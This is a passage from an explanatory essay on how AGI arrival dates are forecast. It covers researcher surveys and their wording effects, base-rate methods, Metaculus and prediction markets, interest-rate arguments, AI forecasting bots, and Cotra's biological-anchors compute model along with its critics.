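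One explanation is that respondents asked about occupations think of laws, trade unions and customers who prefer a human. The survey tells both groups to consider what is feasible, not what society will adopt, and to ignore any advantage that comes only from being human, such as eligibility for a jury, but some respondents may have overlooked this. *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, a commentary on the 2023 results, describes the answers as hard to believe if meant literally. They would imply that people build AI that is better at everything, including AI research, and then leave much of the work to humans for two generations.

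The questions that come first may matter more. Before AI Impacts asked about full automation, it asked the same people about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and asked them to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, which brings hard cases to mind. No such questions precede the HLMI question, so respondents may think of tasks as something like benchmark problems. This seems the most likely explanation, but the survey wasn't designed to test it, and according to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey still don't know why the gap is so large.

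*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) treats the two questions as measurements of the same thing and pools the 2023 answers. The combined curve reaches 20% in 2048 and 80% in 2103. This range is harder to quote than "2047", but it better describes what the researchers believed, because people with a settled view of when machines will surpass them would not change the date by half a century when asked about "occupations" instead of "tasks".

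The label HLMI has two meanings. Müller and Bostrom's respondents were told it meant AI that is as good as a typical person at most professions, and they put it around 2040. Respondents to the 2016 AI Impacts survey were told it meant AI that is better than people at everything, and they put it at 2061. Because the definitions differ, the later date doesn't show that experts had become more doubtful. Even specialists mix the definitions up. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, attributes Müller and Bostrom's less demanding definition to the 2023 survey when it discusses how much that survey's wording mattered.

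### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts also varies the form of the question, asking half of the respondents for the years in which the chance of arrival reaches 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half for the chance of arrival within set numbers of years. Someone with a definite probability curve in mind would give points on the same curve either way.

In the 2016 survey, forecasts depended on whether respondents were asked for a year or a probability. The median respondent asked for a year put a 50% chance of HLMI 40 years ahead, while the median respondent asked for the probability of HLMI within 40 years said 30%. Asking for a probability made HLMI seem considerably further off, even though the event, definition and population were the same. One possible reason is that people asked to name a year for "50%" have to accept that such a year exists, while people asked for a probability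 can easily choose a low one. AI Impacts responded by keeping both forms and averaging across them, which makes the results comparable between rounds but doesn't show which form is closer to what people think.

All the dates also assume that scientific activity continues "without major negative disruption", as AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) notes. This excludes a world war or a long ban on AI research. Because respondents are asked to leave out most such decisions, the surveys can't support the claim that AGI will come whatever people decide.

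### Do researchers think present methods are enough?

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, published the report of its Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research. The panel surveyed 475 people, about two-thirds of them academics. Of the respondents, 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed.

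The panel didn't ask when AGI would arrive or whether it would come by another route, though critics of the AI companies often cite this result as evidence that AGI is far away. A researcher who expects one new idea in 2028 and AGI in 2030 could honestly tick "very unlikely", and so could one who thinks AGI is impossible. Some respondents may also have taken "scaling up current approaches" to mean only larger models and more text, while others may have included newer techniques, such as training a model by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. The 76% is good evidence that most of these researchers thought something was missing, but weak evidence of how hard they thought it would be to find.

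A smaller poll asked when AGI would arrive and whether current methods could produce it. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers who had published on AI, as Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports. The poll defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those in its training. By that definition, 22.3% said that AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and another 19.4% in three to five years. Only 3.9% thought it impossible. Yet 52.4% said that AGI required a fundamental breakthrough, while 19.4% thought current methods were sufficient and 26.2% thought they might be.

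Together, 66% placed AGI in the present or within five years. Since 66% and 52.4% total more than 100%, at least 18% of respondents must have given both answers, so they did not think the need for a breakthrough meant a long wait. The percentages themselves deserve little weight, because there were only 103 respondents and a trade publication chose them. But the overlap shows why the AAAI result should not be read as a forecast that AGI will arrive late.

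### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) improves on one-off surveys by questioning the same people repeatedly. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveys computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy researchers every month. It puts the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. When a panel's average changes, the organisers can check whether its members changed their minds or different members answered.

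The AGI forecast that Lee cites comes from the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. To count as AGI in that forecast, a system must beat the top 10% of professionals at 90% of non-physical tasks for at most five times the human cost. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the system must also be commercially available and must reach that threshold in every mainly non-physical occupation, measured against professionals' performance in 2025.

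The word "every" makes this a strict definition. A system that outperformed the best accountants, programmers and lawyers but was mediocre at diplomacy would not meet it, and neither would a system that a company kept for its own use.

The experts gave an 80% chance that the milestone comes before 2100. Assuming it does, their median date was 2050, and they gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median of 2047. Without that assumption, the experts' chances fall to 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. Their unconditional median is around 2057, because an overall chance of 50% corresponds to a conditional chance of 62.5%, halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065. This is approximate, because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

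The institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists would *agree* that AGI exists, and for the year in which that would happen. The organisers can settle this question with a vote, but forecasters have to predict the panel's opinion as well as the technology. Someone who is certain that AGI will arrive in 2040, but expects the panel to argue over it for five years, should answer 2045. The panel might also agree too early if an impressive product carries its members away. Forecasters also can't know who will sit on the panel in the 2080s.

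A footnote in the institute's summary makes the target less clear by defining the milestone as the first year in which a commercial system outperforms "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". The main definition requires a system to beat nine professionals in ten, which it could do while still falling well short of the best one.

LEAP's milestone is easier than AI Impacts' HLMI in most respects, since it leaves out physical work, tolerates failure at a tenth of the tasks and allows a much higher cost. The LEAP experts also answered 16 months later, after a period of rapid progress. Yet their median, even assuming that AGI arrives, is eight years later than that of AI Impacts. The groups differ, because LEAP includes economists and policy researchers as well as people who build AI, and the need for agreement may add some years. Whatever the reason, the difficulty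 of the definitions alone doesn't explain the order of the dates.

The panel's other answers in the same wave suggest that "AGI by 2050" understates how much change the experts expect. The institute asked them to place AI in 2040 on a ten-level scale of technological impact, where level 8 is comparable to electricity, 9 to agriculture and 10 to the rise of humans. On average, they gave a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. They therefore saw a combined 35% chance that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as agriculture did, but their AGI answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The comparison is rough because the impact figures are averages and the AGI figures are medians. Still, many panelists apparently think that AI could transform the world without passing LEAP's test for AGI.

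### A dispute over LEAP's wording

The first wave, in the summer of 2025, asked panelists whether a "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" progress scenario would best match the state of AI at the end of 2030, with no option for "none of these". Even in the slow scenario, AI could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots could make coffee and empty a dishwasher in some homes. Critics argued that starting the scale there leads people to treat considerable progress as the minimum. One of the researchers replied that panelists only had to choose the *best* match, so the slow scenario also covered anything slower. That is a fair reading of the instructions, but panelists can still infer from a label like "slow" what the organisers consider normal.

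The second objection was more serious, and the institute accepted it. It had asked what share of panelists would choose each scenario in 2030, then reported the answers as probabilities. A predicted share differs from a probability, just as getting 55% of the vote differs from having a 55% chance of winning. A panelist who expected 23% of colleagues to choose "rapid" would answer 23% whether or not they were confident in that figure. The launch announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

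The format of a question alone can change the answer greatly. In an earlier study, from 2023, the same institute asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 in two formats. The median was 5% when respondents gave a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they gave odds of one in some number and saw examples such as the chance of a lightning strike. Very small probabilities are especially hard to express, so the effect on AGI dates is probably much smaller. But AI Impacts found the same kind of problem with ordinary probabilities in 2016.

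### Who answers

For the 2024 survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues the year before, and about 10% replied. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) had already objected to the previous round's 15% response rate, arguing that researchers who don't worry about AI may not have opened the survey and would have answered differently.

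In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that she paid people to take part, and that 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end. She also shows that respondents who had thought little about the social effects of very capable AI gave the same median estimate of extinction risk as everyone else. This is a convincing check on the risk figures, but not on the predicted dates. A 2025 survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers had a response rate of 4%.

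Two known biases make the published dates too late. People who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to respond in 2023, and those who did respond expected HLMI earlier than other respondents did. Portfolio adds that the 2024 sample probably includes too few staff of the leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts drew its list. If these staff share their employers' expectations, having too few of them also makes the published dates later.

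A bias in the other direction could come from people who refuse on principle. Grace mentions a tiny informal poll which suggested that something like 10% of non-respondents had declined because of their opinions. She doubts that the share is so high and thinks the effect would be small anyway. The arithmetic is less reassuring. At a 15% response rate, 10% of the non-respondents is 8.5 people in every 100, against 15 who answered. If the 15 give HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 and the 8.5 would have given it 20%, then including them lowers the figure to

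(15 × 50% + 8.5 × 20%) / 23.5 ≈ 39%.

The 20% is an invented figure, and nobody knows what the people who refused think about dates. But a plausible amount of refusal could shift the median by years, though it could hardly move it from 2047 to "never".

### Knowing AI and knowing how to forecast

Researchers who train neural networks know far more than most people about how they learn, but predicting when machines will do every job also takes some knowledge of surgery, law and prices. Forecasters improve mainly by making many predictions and checking the results, and few AI researchers have had that practice with events decades away. Grace says there is "little reason to think these forecasts are highly reliable". She still defends asking for them, because governments have to make decisions that depend on guesses about AI, and it is better to see informed people's guesses than to leave them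 unstated.

LEAP usefully surveys both experts and superforecasters, who have practice in forecasting but usually lack the experts' technical knowledge. The two groups' median dates for AGI are only three years apart, which rules out the suspicion that the experts' date merely reflects enthusiasm for their own field. The two medians are not fully independent evidence, because both groups follow the same news and superforecasters routinely consult what experts have said.

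Experts within a group can also disagree widely even when the medians of different groups agree. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that when LEAP asked about the chance that AI would, by 2040, solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a handful of famous problems in mathematics, a quarter of the experts said 81% or more and another quarter said 30% or less. AI has since solved one, and in late 2025 benchmark results were already outpacing most of the panel's short-term forecasts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

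### How quickly the answers age

The 2024 AI Impacts survey came out 21 months after it was conducted. That delay could matter a great deal, because the HLMI date had moved 12 years closer in the one year between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. The "2042" that newspapers reported in autumn 2026 reflected what researchers thought before GPT-5 was released.

LEAP publishes faster, but even its eighth wave became outdated before it closed. The institute asked how long a software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, any AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. Three days before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes, about double that record, for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Experts who answered in April did not have this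 result.

Opinions about the distant future seem to change more slowly than the records do. Between the first and eighth waves, about nine months apart, experts' average rating of AI's impact by 2040 rose only from 7.86 to 8.06 on the ten-level scale, and about three-quarters of the panelists who answered both times stayed within one level of their earlier forecast. The experts may have been right not to react to every new result, or slow to notice that the pace had changed. The eighth wave can't show which, because it closed in May, before the summer when, by Amodei's account, progress became drastically faster.

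## How do forecasting platforms, markets and base rates yield a date?

Surveys depend on what people think about AI, but a much cruder method estimates AGI's arrival using only the number of years researchers have tried and failed to build it. Many experienced forecasters start with this kind of estimate, called a base rate, and then adjust it for whatever else they know.

### A date from failure alone

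The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how sure someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, turns the puzzle round and applies it to AGI, which has so far failed to appear every year. Suppose that each year of research has the same chance *p* of producing AGI, that nobody knows *p*, and that at the outset every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. For a given *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The average over all values of *p* is

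∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 1)

By the same step, the chance of n + m failures in a row is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing this by 1/(n + 1) gives the chance of *m* more failures once *n* have happened. The chance that AGI arrives within the next *m* years is therefore

1 − (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) = m/(n + m + 1)

Historians usually date AI research from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, so by 2026 the field had gone 70 years without producing AGI. That record gives a 10/81 chance, or about 12%, of AGI within the next ten years, and a 50% chance within 71 years, by 2097.

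Applied to the early years of AI research, the rule is far too optimistic for such an ambitious project. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) points out that it would have given the scientists at Dartmouth a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. These early figures also depend on an arbitrary choice of unit. Counting each month, rather than each year, as an attempt raises the ten-year figure to 99%. After 70 years the unit hardly matters (monthly attempts give 12.5% for the next decade), but the excessive optimism at the start still inflates the estimate.

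Davidson's remedy is to replace the 50% with a more plausible chance of success in the first year, 1/N. In the simplest version of his method, the chance of AGI in the next *m* years becomes

m/(N + n + m − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. Davidson prefers 300, which gives a 10/379, or 2.6%, chance of AGI in the next ten years. He reached that value by comparing AGI with other things, such as hard mathematical conjectures and technologies that changed the nature of work. One of his lists has 11 ambitious technologies that scientists deliberately set out to develop. The median took 75 years, so 70 years without AGI is not unusual by that standard. He considers a first-year probability anywhere from 1/1000 to 1/100 reasonable, which puts the ten-year figure between 0.9% and 5.6%.

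He also varies what counts as an attempt. Instead of a year, it can be a 1% increase in the total work that AI researchers have ever done, or a 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest AI system. These quantities grow quickly, so many attempts fit into a short time. A single tenfold increase in computing power contains about 231 of them. Finally, he tries a later starting date, 2000, on the argument that earlier failures tell us little because computers as powerful as the brain were unaffordable. In 2021 these choices gave the following chances of AGI by 2036:

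| What counts as an attempt | Low first-year chance | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Growth in research work | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Growth in computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Davidson combined these approaches, with a 10% initial weight on AGI being impossible, and estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100. He thought other reasonable inputs could put the 2036 figure anywhere from 1% to 18%. The method therefore mainly shows how much the date depends on assumptions that nobody can check. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* called the method useless, because there is no clear-cut "first trial" at building AGI whose chance of success anyone could estimate.

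It still shows that past failure is weak evidence that AGI is far off. If the chance of AGI was 1/300 in the first year, 70 years of failure lower the annual chance only to 1/370. Anyone who thinks AGI has almost no chance in the coming decades must have some other reason, such as a belief that it would always take many centuries.

The more serious objection is that the method ignores how close present systems are to AGI. Davidson imagines someone isolated since 1956 who is told only the yearly figures for researchers and computing power, and that AGI has not arrived. That person would assign the same probability whether the best program could barely play draughts or could prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians for a century. In 2021 Davidson thought this omission made his near-term figures too high, because AI was then far from general. After the progress of 2026, it is more likely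 to make them too low.

### Metaculus and its two questions

Metaculus is a website where anyone can forecast events and earn points for accuracy. For a question about a date, it averages its users' probability curves, much as AI Impacts does with its survey answers, but gives recent forecasts more weight. This reduces the influence of old opinions, but it also means the date can change because different people have forecast recently, even if nobody has changed their mind.

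Two of its questions are widely quoted as forecasts of AGI. The older one was first called simply Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, and Metaculus now describes its subject as "weakly general AI". The newer question, opened in August 2020, is about "general AI". In both, a single system has to pass four tests:

| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
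|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test at the standard of the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for chatbots | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, and judges who try hard to expose the machine |
| Language or knowledge | 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences that take common sense to interpret | An average of 90% on a large set of questions from many academic subjects |
| Mathematics or programming | A score in the top quarter on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam | 90% on programming problems at job-interview level, counting only the first answer |
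| Game or physical task | Exploring all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | Assembling a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions |

The median Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI was 2050 in early 2020. It later moved to October 2042 and then, within about a year, to January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. The median for general AI has moved both earlier and later. When 1,499 people had forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* (2020), the median was April 2030, and the middle half of the probability ran from October 2026 to April 2038. By mid-March 2026, there were about 1,800 forecasters and the median had moved later, to September 2032, according to a copy of the page in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*.

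An AI could pass all four of the harder tests and still be something few people would call AGI. None of the tests requires it to remember what it learned the day before, the ability on which GPT-5 scored zero. *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, a copy of the question on Manifold, where people bet with play money, can be settled in three ways, one of which requires only a "confident credible statement" from the developers that their system could pass. On another Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a handful of traders put the chance at 76% that whatever settles the question won't deserve to be called AGI.

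The tests could also exclude an AI that ran companies and made discoveries in every science, if it couldn't assemble a model car or if the judges recognised it as a machine, perhaps because it answered too quickly or knew too much. The Metaculus date is therefore partly a forecast of robotic dexterity and of how well a machine can pretend to be human, and it could differ by years from the date when AI takes over most office work.

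### Small teams of forecasters

Samotsvety (2023), a group known for its record in forecasting contests, asked eight of its members when AGI would arrive. Its criterion resembles the Turing test in the harder Metaculus question, but the machine has to compete with a person who is in the top 5% for general knowledge and can consult experts. The group told the members to apply the spirit of the definition, because judges might still be able to identify an AI long after it had become extremely capable and valuable. On average, they gave a 10% chance by 2026, a 50% chance by 2041 and a 90% chance by 2164.

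The individual medians behind this average ranged from 2034 to 2060. The 2164 figure comes from only six of the eight forecasters, because the other two gave no date for a 90% chance. They thought there was a 10% to 20% chance that some catastrophe would prevent AGI from ever being built. The group also said that its figures depended heavily on whether China would blockade or invade Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made.

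The members' estimate had risen quickly from their previous forecast, which put the chance of AGI within 20 years at only 32%. They attributed the rise partly to the time they had spent using the latest AI and partly to a change of method. Some still gave weight to Laplace's rule, but as a group they relied more on imagining how AI would develop year by year.

Sentinel, a team that forecasts global risks, asked a harder question in 2026: when will AI be much better than the best human at every cognitive task? Its five forecasters gave median dates of 2030, 2030, 2031, 2038 and 2050. Sentinel reported the middle one, 2031; the mean was about 2036. The forecasters assumed that no government or company would deliberately slow AI down and that no catastrophe would happen first.

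### Betting on AGI

On a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract pays $1, a price of 12 cents implies roughly a 12% chance, and anyone who knows better can make money by correcting the price. The Information reported that prices on Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest such markets, implied an 11% to 15% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI in the following year. These contracts pay out on an announcement, so traders have to guess whether OpenAI will choose to make one as well as what it will build. Traders on Manifold, who bet only play money, thought AGI was about equally likely to come before or after 2036.

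Real money is a weak incentive when the date is distant. A contract might pay $1 at the end of 2040 if AGI has arrived by then. For a trader who gives that a 60% chance, buying at 50 cents has an expected gain of 20%. Over 14 years, that is 1.3% a year, while a safe bond might pay 4%. To match the bond, the trader would have to buy at 35 cents or less. By the same calculation, they would bet against AGI only if the price rose to about 77 cents. At any price in between, a trader with a firm opinion has no reason to act on it, and the price could stay wrong for years. A platform can reduce the problem by paying interest on the money that traders have tied up.

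Paying interest on traders' stakes doesn't remove every drawback of betting on when AGI will arrive. People who expect AGI to kill everyone couldn't collect their winnings, and people who expect it to make everyone rich would receive theirs when they need money least. Skilled forecasters concentrate on short-term contracts because those don't have these drawbacks.

### Do interest rates contain a forecast?

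Bond markets are vastly larger than prediction markets, and they already deal in promises that run for 30 years. In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued that bond prices therefore show whether investors expect AGI. (The EMH is the efficient-market hypothesis, the idea that prices reflect what investors know.) People who expect to be far richer in twenty years have little reason to save now, and people who expect to be dead have even less. If either belief were common, people would save less and borrow more, and real interest rates, which are rates after inflation, would have to rise until enough people were willing to lend. The textbook version is

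r = ρ + θg

Here *r* is the real interest rate, ρ measures people's impatience, *g* is the expected growth of their consumption, and θ measures how quickly extra money loses value to them as they get richer. With ρ at 1%, θ at 1 and growth at 2%, the real rate is 3%. If investors were certain that AGI was about to raise growth to 30% a year, the rate would be 31%. Long-term real rates were far below that when the three economists wrote. They concluded that either such an AI was not close or the markets were badly wrong. If the markets were wrong, someone who expected such an AI soon could profit by betting against long-term bonds.

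The argument is good, but it works best against certainty. Suppose investors see a probability *q* that, before a bond matures in *T* years, AGI will either kill them or make them so rich that the payout hardly matters to them. The bond is then worth about a fraction *q* less today, and its yearly return rises by roughly

−ln(1 − q)/T

For a ten-year bond and a 20% chance of AGI, that is 2.2 percentage points. Ordinary events can hide a change this large. The real return on ten-year US government bonds rose by about three points between late 2021 and late 2023, mainly because the central bank was fighting inflation.

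The effect on interest rates also depends on who would receive the new wealth. If workers expected AGI to enrich the owners of AI companies and leave most workers without wages, they might save more, which would push rates down. A rise in rates would be ambiguous too, since companies borrowing heavily for data centres can cause one whether or not AGI follows. An investor who thinks the bond market is wrong may, like the trader with the 2040 contract, have to bear losses for years before being proved right. Low rates are fair evidence that most investors were not confident of imminent, world-changing AI, but much weaker evidence about whether those investors were right, or about a form of AGI that changed the economy slowly.

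### AI systems as forecasters

On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. The Cup is a seasonal forecasting contest on questions that settle within months. AI systems also came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that, while the contest was under way, human forecasters on Metaculus put the chance that a bot would win at 15%.

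These systems use ordinary language models inside a program that guides them through the research. Some have models from several companies investigate different parts of a question and then debate the answer. Developers can test a model repeatedly on the same past event, which they can't do with a human forecaster. They give it only information from before the event, see what it predicts, change its instructions and run it again.

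On ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median member of the public once ranked second, behind superforecasters. AI models had pushed that rank down to 22nd by October 2025, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. In July 2026 the institute found that the best AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. *Telling the Future* (2026), a newsletter by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, attributes this mostly to the AI's diligence, since in half an hour it can do research that would take the forecaster a week, such as reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic. It adds that the tournaments are closer to exhibition matches than to strict tests of humans against machines.

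Profits support the rankings. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months. He told Astral Codex Ten that he couldn't do it again, because his AI had already taken most of the easy money.

### From months to decades

If the winning AI were asked for the date of AGI, its answer would be hard to check. The same problem arose when Astral Codex Ten asked two AI systems whether the rate of common colds in the United States would halve by 2040. One gave a probability of 7% and the other 8.8%, while a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. The agreement suggests the forecasts are consistent, but nobody can check their accuracy before 2040. One system also wrote that halving colds would be extraordinarily hard "without transformative AI acceleration", so even a forecast about colds depended on a view about AI.

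Forecasters become less accurate the further ahead they look. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues, in which superforecasters distinguished what would happen from what would not as well at 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters did at 60. But September 2032 was still more than 2,000 days away when this year's Cup ended. Samotsvety warns that its record comes mostly from questions that settled within 12 months. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by a careers charity, makes the same point about all such groups and adds that AGI would be radically different from the events their members have practised on.

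Forecasts of AGI may be unreliable more because AI is hard to predict than because they look far ahead. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that forecasters underestimated the speed of AI progress even over periods of months, and that superforecasters were the most mistaken. Astral Codex Ten reports that in the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year.

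Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute disagree about what to conclude. Some see no special problem. If AI progressed faster than expected for a single reason, dozens of failed predictions amount to one piece of bad luck, and forecasters may do better in future. Others suspect that the usual method of making small adjustments to a base rate fails for AI, and that trusting one big idea, such as the scaling laws, works better, although it is usually the worse approach. The second explanation seems more likely, because the errors continued after forecasters had had several years to notice them. If it is right, a forecaster's good general record is a weak reason to prefer their date for AGI.

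AGI forecasts also tend to be conditional, for example on the absence of a slowdown. About a year earlier, the institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on simple ones. It is now testing them on Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what follows. The experts also said that asking an AI to assume rapid progress doesn't help, because the AI raises its estimates on every question about AI without working out the implications.

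## How is a date calculated from computing power?

Forecasters who rely on one big idea about AI usually choose computing power. If more computing power reliably makes AI more capable, they can calculate a date by estimating how much it would take to train an AGI, projecting how much the largest AI project will be able to use each year, and finding the first year when that amount is enough.

They express both amounts as effective compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training multiplied by the gains from more efficient algorithms. If researchers learn to train an equally good model with a third of the operations, effective compute triples even if the hardware stays the same.

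Suppose the largest training run so far used C operations, AGI requires R, and effective compute grows by a factor of g each year. The wait in years is

t = log(R/C) / log(g)

If C is 10²⁷ and g is 10, a requirement R of 10³⁰ would be met in three years and one of 10³⁶ in nine. If g is 5, the waits are 4.3 and 12.9 years. Forecasters can measure past growth, but they have to guess R because nobody has trained an AGI. Estimates of R have ranged from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹, so the date depends mostly on that guess.

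### Biological anchors

In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to use the human brain, the one general intelligence known to exist, to estimate how much computing power "transformative AI" would need. She used the term for AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She warned when she posted the report that its estimates were "very much in flux", but it became the best-known calculation of its kind. In an interview for AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she defined transformative AI as AI that would make the economy grow ten times faster than before. An AI might do that without matching people at every kind of cognitive work, so her dates are not strictly dates for AGI.

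Cotra asked how much computing it took to "train" the brain. The question has several reasonable answers, and she used six, which she called biological anchors. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* sets out her central estimate for each and the weight she gave it:

| Anchor | What it measures | Operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's activity from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
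| Neural network, short tasks | Training on tasks of 1 to 1,000 seconds | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | Training a network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium tasks | Training on tasks of 1,000 seconds to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long tasks | Training on tasks of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
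| None of these | AI needs far more than the anchors suggest | – | 10% |

The lifetime anchor's direct comparison with a growing brain gives about 10²⁷ operations, which Cotra raised to 10²⁸. She still gave this anchor little weight, partly because machines tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. It also implied a substantial chance that a training run the size of AlphaStar's would be enough for transformative AI, but AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, had no transformative effect. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10²¹ creatures were alive at any moment and that the average one computed about as much as a nematode, a tiny worm.

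She put most of the weight, 65%, on artificial neural networks that process as much per second as a brain does. The cost of training one is roughly

operations per second of experience × seconds per example × number of examples

Cotra based the processing speed on the brain's, and the number of examples on how existing networks' need for data increases with their size. Her largest source of uncertainty was the seconds per example, or "effective horizon length", which measures how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the network better or worse. This takes about a second for a model that predicts the next word, but might take years for one that directs a research programme. Each thousandfold increase in this length raises her estimate about 300-fold.

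The genome anchor combines the brain's processing speed with a much smaller network. It also assumes that each training example is very long, because in evolution it took most of a lifetime for a mutation's benefit to become clear.

To project the supply, Cotra assumed that algorithms would double in efficiency every two to three years. The price of computing would halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen a millionfold. After 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years, up to a limit of 1% of the largest economy's GDP. The result was about an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid false precision.

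In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her own median to 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 35% by 2036. Her main reason was that she now required less of the AI. She had pictured one that could do almost everything a scientist working remotely can do, but now thought automating most AI research would be enough, because the rest would follow quickly. If people needed ten years to build an AI scientist, tools that made them ten times faster would cut the wait to one year. Programming also seemed learnable from short tasks, which made the anchors that require less computing more plausible. And she had underestimated how much computing a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of almost ten. On her assumptions, prices would take about eight years to fall that much.

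Much of the ten-year shift therefore came from a new view of what AI would have to do, not from new evidence about its abilities. Cotra acknowledged pressures on her judgment in both directions, since most of her friends expected AI soon, but a large change would make her earlier forecast look unreasonable. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, early 2026), she gave a 10% chance that AI would do all AI research without human help by the end of that year.

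### Does the brain show what AGI needs?

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued against Cotra by comparing computation with energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects AGI to arrive as soon as engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Predicting AGI's arrival from energy sounds absurd because we know how differently brains and chips use energy. Yudkowsky argued that they use computation just as differently, and that Cotra's method sounds sensible only because we know less about that difference. He also argued that the computation needed for AGI falls as people learn more about how to build minds, and that nobody can predict how fast.

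Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (Karnofsky, 2021) that the method can work even if AGI doesn't resemble a brain. The calculation estimates when a crude, expensive route to AGI would become affordable, and by then somebody will probably have taken that route or found a cheaper one. Karnofsky therefore reads the result as a soft upper limit on the arrival date. Cotra treated it as a rough central estimate because she thought bottlenecks outside the model, such as data and regulation, could offset the cheaper routes.

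Karnofsky also conceded that her report gives people who expect AI sooner on other grounds no reason to change their minds. If he is right, it is a mistake to cite "2050" as evidence against a forecast of 2030.

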